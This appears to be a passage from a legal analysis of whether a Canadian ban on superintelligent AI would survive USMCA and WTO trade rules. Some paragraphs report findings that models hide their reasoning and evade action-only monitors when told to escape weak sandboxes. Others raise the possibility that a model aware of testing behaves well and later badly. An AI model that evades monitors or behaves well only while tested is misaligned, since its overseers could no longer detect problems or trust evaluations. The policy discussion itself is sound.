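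These numbers support the claim that governments may have little time to react, but they are much weaker evidence on whether anyone will be hurt. A model that can finish a 27-hour programming job half the time is very useful, and METR's tasks do not measure how likely it is to act against its users. The United States would add that one would expect AI to do best on well-specified software problems.

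The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) examines whether people could notice a problem in time. It reports that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments for testing software), recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning for overseeing models.

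A licensing test is only useful if a model cannot hide what it is able to do, and this report gives Canada grounds to doubt that this condition holds. The finding matters for that reason, even though the models were following instructions to escape from deliberately weak sandboxes, and a monitor that saw more than their actions might have caught more of them.

Canada therefore has evidence that models are quickly becoming more capable, that they sometimes break rules together, and that they are becoming harder to monitor, but it has no direct evidence that this will lead to mass deaths. The asbestos ruling allows a government to rely on qualified scientists who are in the minority, and some people inside the industry share Canada's fear. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill, told the Associated Press that the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for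 humanity" on the current path. That statement is not an analysis, and after the Mexican corn case, Canada would need a risk assessment that explained how each finding about the models could lead to serious harm and how confident its experts were at each step.

### How much would a Canadian ban help?

Even if the panel accepted that the danger was real, it would ask how much the law reduces it. This is a serious problem for Canada, because if a laboratory in California built a system able to destroy humanity, Canadians would be in the same danger whether or not Canada had banned such systems. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Their argument is much stronger against a Canadian pause.

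Canada could answer that its ban would still keep dangerous systems out of its hospitals and power stations, and that each national ban makes an international agreement to ban them easier to reach. The American bill would direct the government to seek such agreements. A panel might accept Canada's answer if Canada was negotiating one, but would be less likely to if Canada's ban stood alone and Canada had no plan to change that.

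An identically worded ban would contribute far more in the United States, where most of these laboratories are. If the US government enacted it and Canada complained on behalf of a Toronto company, the American defence would be considerably stronger on this point.

### Could a licence replace the ban?

The United States would not have to look far for less restrictive alternatives, because American politicians have proposed several:

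- U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, would have the Energy Department set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI.
- Rep. Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a discussion draft, provides for safety frameworks and independent verification organisations.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

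Canada could quickly dismiss the voluntary guidelines. A company willing to take the risk could ignore them, so they would not give Canada its chosen level of protection.

Audits are a better proposal, but they mostly complement other rules. An auditor can check, as in Illinois, whether a company tests its models and protects their weights as it promised, but cannot make a model safe if nobody knows what a safe model would look like.

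With staged release, a company would give a new model to a few hundred trusted users, then to businesses, and only later to the public. This works well against misuse, since the company can fix a weakness before criminals find it. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. If Canada is worried about a system escaping from its developer, a rule about customers would apply too late, because the escape could happen before any customer has access.

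A licence is the most serious alternative to a ban. If a test can reveal a danger, such as help with making a virus, Canada would have trouble explaining why it banned models that could have passed. The precursor ban is especially hard to defend on this point. A model that speeds up AI research may be safe to use in a hospital, but the bill would forbid it just because that trait "could lead to" something worse.

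The bill's licensing system also weakens the case for its pause. Once the pause ends, companies could develop advanced AI with a charter and release it after approval. If Canada copied that system, it would be admitting that licences are good enough for very capable models. The United States could then ask why Canada needed the pause, and why it should last until a department had filled its vacancies, since the pace of hiring has nothing to do with the risk. Canada could much more easily defend a pause with a fixed end date, which it promised to extend only if a fresh assessment showed that the danger remained.

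Superintelligence is different because the test might not reveal the danger. A system that knew it was being tested could behave well for 60 days and then behave badly. Canada could cite the British findings on monitoring and argue that it had chosen to eliminate a risk that a licence would only reduce. Under the gambling and asbestos rulings, that argument can be enough to defeat a proposed alternative.

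The United States would reply that the ban does not have to be permanent. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, and certainly needs an AI agency, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Canada could answer much of this criticism by letting its regulator lift the ban once reliable tests existed.

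| Canada's rule | Would it breach the services chapter? | Likely result under the general exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on systems able to destroy or disempower humanity | Possibly | A fair chance, if Canada shows that its own ban helps |
| Ban on systems that outperform people at most tasks | Probably | Uncertain |
| Ban on systems with one precursor trait | Probably, for traits that customers are paying for | Canada would probably lose |
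| Pause until a department is staffed | Only if it keeps foreign models out | Canada would probably lose unless it set an end date |
| Licence after a government test | Probably not | A good chance, if Canada needed a defence |

Canada could still have trouble defending the licence if it administered it badly. If American officials had just spent two months testing the same model for the same dangers, the United States would ask Canada to accept their results. Canada should agree unless it had a specific reason to distrust the tests.

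### The essential security exception

Canada also has a much less demanding defence in Article 32.2 of USMCA, which lets a government apply measures that "it considers necessary" for "the protection of its own essential security interests". The exception covers every chapter, including investment, and has no chapeau. The words "it considers" leave the judgement of necessity largely to the government that adopted the law, so the panel would not go through Canada's alternatives one by one.

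The article also lets a government withhold information if it determines that disclosure would harm its essential security. This could matter a lot for AI, because the best evidence about a model's ability to design weapons may be secret. Canada could refuse to show the panel its classified tests under the general exceptions, but it would then have less proof that its law was necessary. The essential security exception would require it to prove far less.

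The WTO's version is narrower because a government may rely on the same words, "which it considers necessary", only in listed situations. GATS Article XIV *bis* lists nuclear materials, services that supply the military, and action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The EU's agreement with the United Kingdom has a similar list, but its part on military supplies mentions technology as well as goods and services. The CPTPP's wording is almost identical to USMCA's and has no list.

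A British ban on superintelligence would therefore face different tests depending on who complained. If Japan did, the United Kingdom could invoke the CPTPP's security exception and say that it considered the ban necessary for its security. The United Kingdom would also have to fit the ban into one of the situations listed in its trade agreement with the EU if the EU complained, and a danger from a company's software is not obviously an emergency in international relations.

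### How WTO panels have read the security exception

For decades, WTO members avoided asking for a ruling on the security exception. The first ruling came in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a case Ukraine brought after Russia restricted Ukrainian goods travelling through Russian territory to Central Asia. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review a decision about its security, and the United States, a third party in the case, agreed that such decisions were not for panels to judge.

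The panel disagreed and held that it could decide for itself whether there was an emergency in international relations. It read that phrase as covering armed conflict, serious tension or crisis, and general instability in or around a country, and found that relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 plainly qualified. A government may largely define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must have some plausible connection with them. The panel considered this test easy to meet, and Russia won because it had met it.

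A dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia shows that a government can fail this test. Saudi Arabia had cut off relations with Qatar in 2017. In *Saudi Arabia – Measures concerning the Protection of Intellectual Property Rights* (2020), the panel accepted that keeping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers was part of ending contact with Qatar. But Saudi Arabia had also failed to prosecute a pirate service that was copying the broadcaster's programmes, and the panel saw no plausible connection between that failure and protecting the country.

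The United States lost when it used the exception to defend its 2018 tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. It argued imports threatened the industries its military depended on. In December 2022, panels in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey found that a worldwide surplus of steel was not an emergency in international relations, because such an emergency must be comparable in gravity to war. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeals.

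Under that reading, a government could hardly use the WTO exception to defend an ordinary AI safety law. The defence might succeed if a hostile state were using AI models to attack the country's power grid. Even a well-founded fear that a company might lose control of its own model would probably not be enough.

### When it would succeed under USMCA

USMCA's security exception does not list the situations in which it applies, so a panel could not reject Canada's ban on the ground that there was no emergency. Canada would argue that its own judgement was final. The United States has taken much the same position in its own WTO disputes and would be embarrassed to argue the opposite against Canada. It might prefer to lose, because a ruling that limited Canada's use of the exception would also limit its own use.

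A panel might still insist on good faith and a plausible connection, as the Russian transit panel did. In its trade agreement with Peru, the United States added a footnote requiring panels to find that the exception applies whenever a government invokes it. USMCA has no such footnote, which suggests that a panel can review the claim at least to some extent. Canada would answer that the footnote began with "for greater certainty" and so only spelled out what the same words already meant. I expect most panels would choose a light review over none, since it lets them defer to Canada without giving up their role.
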